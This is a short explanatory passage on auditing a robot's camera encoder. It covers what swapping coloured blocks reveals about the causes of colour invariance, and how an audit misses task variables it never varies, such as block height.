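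The objection is therefore right about the list, but the measurements are still valid. Swapping the blocks gives a small distance whether the hue changes, the objective or the pretraining caused the encoder to ignore colour. The designer can then use the list to help find the cause. If the distance stays small after retraining without hue changes, the hue changes were not the only cause.

The audit misses any task variable that the designer didn't think to vary. An overhead camera may show almost the same picture whether the gripper is holding the block just above the spot or the block is resting on it. If the designer tests only position and colour, the encoder passes, and the robot may never let go of the block. A search over simulated scenes could find this case, but only if the simulator can vary the block's height.
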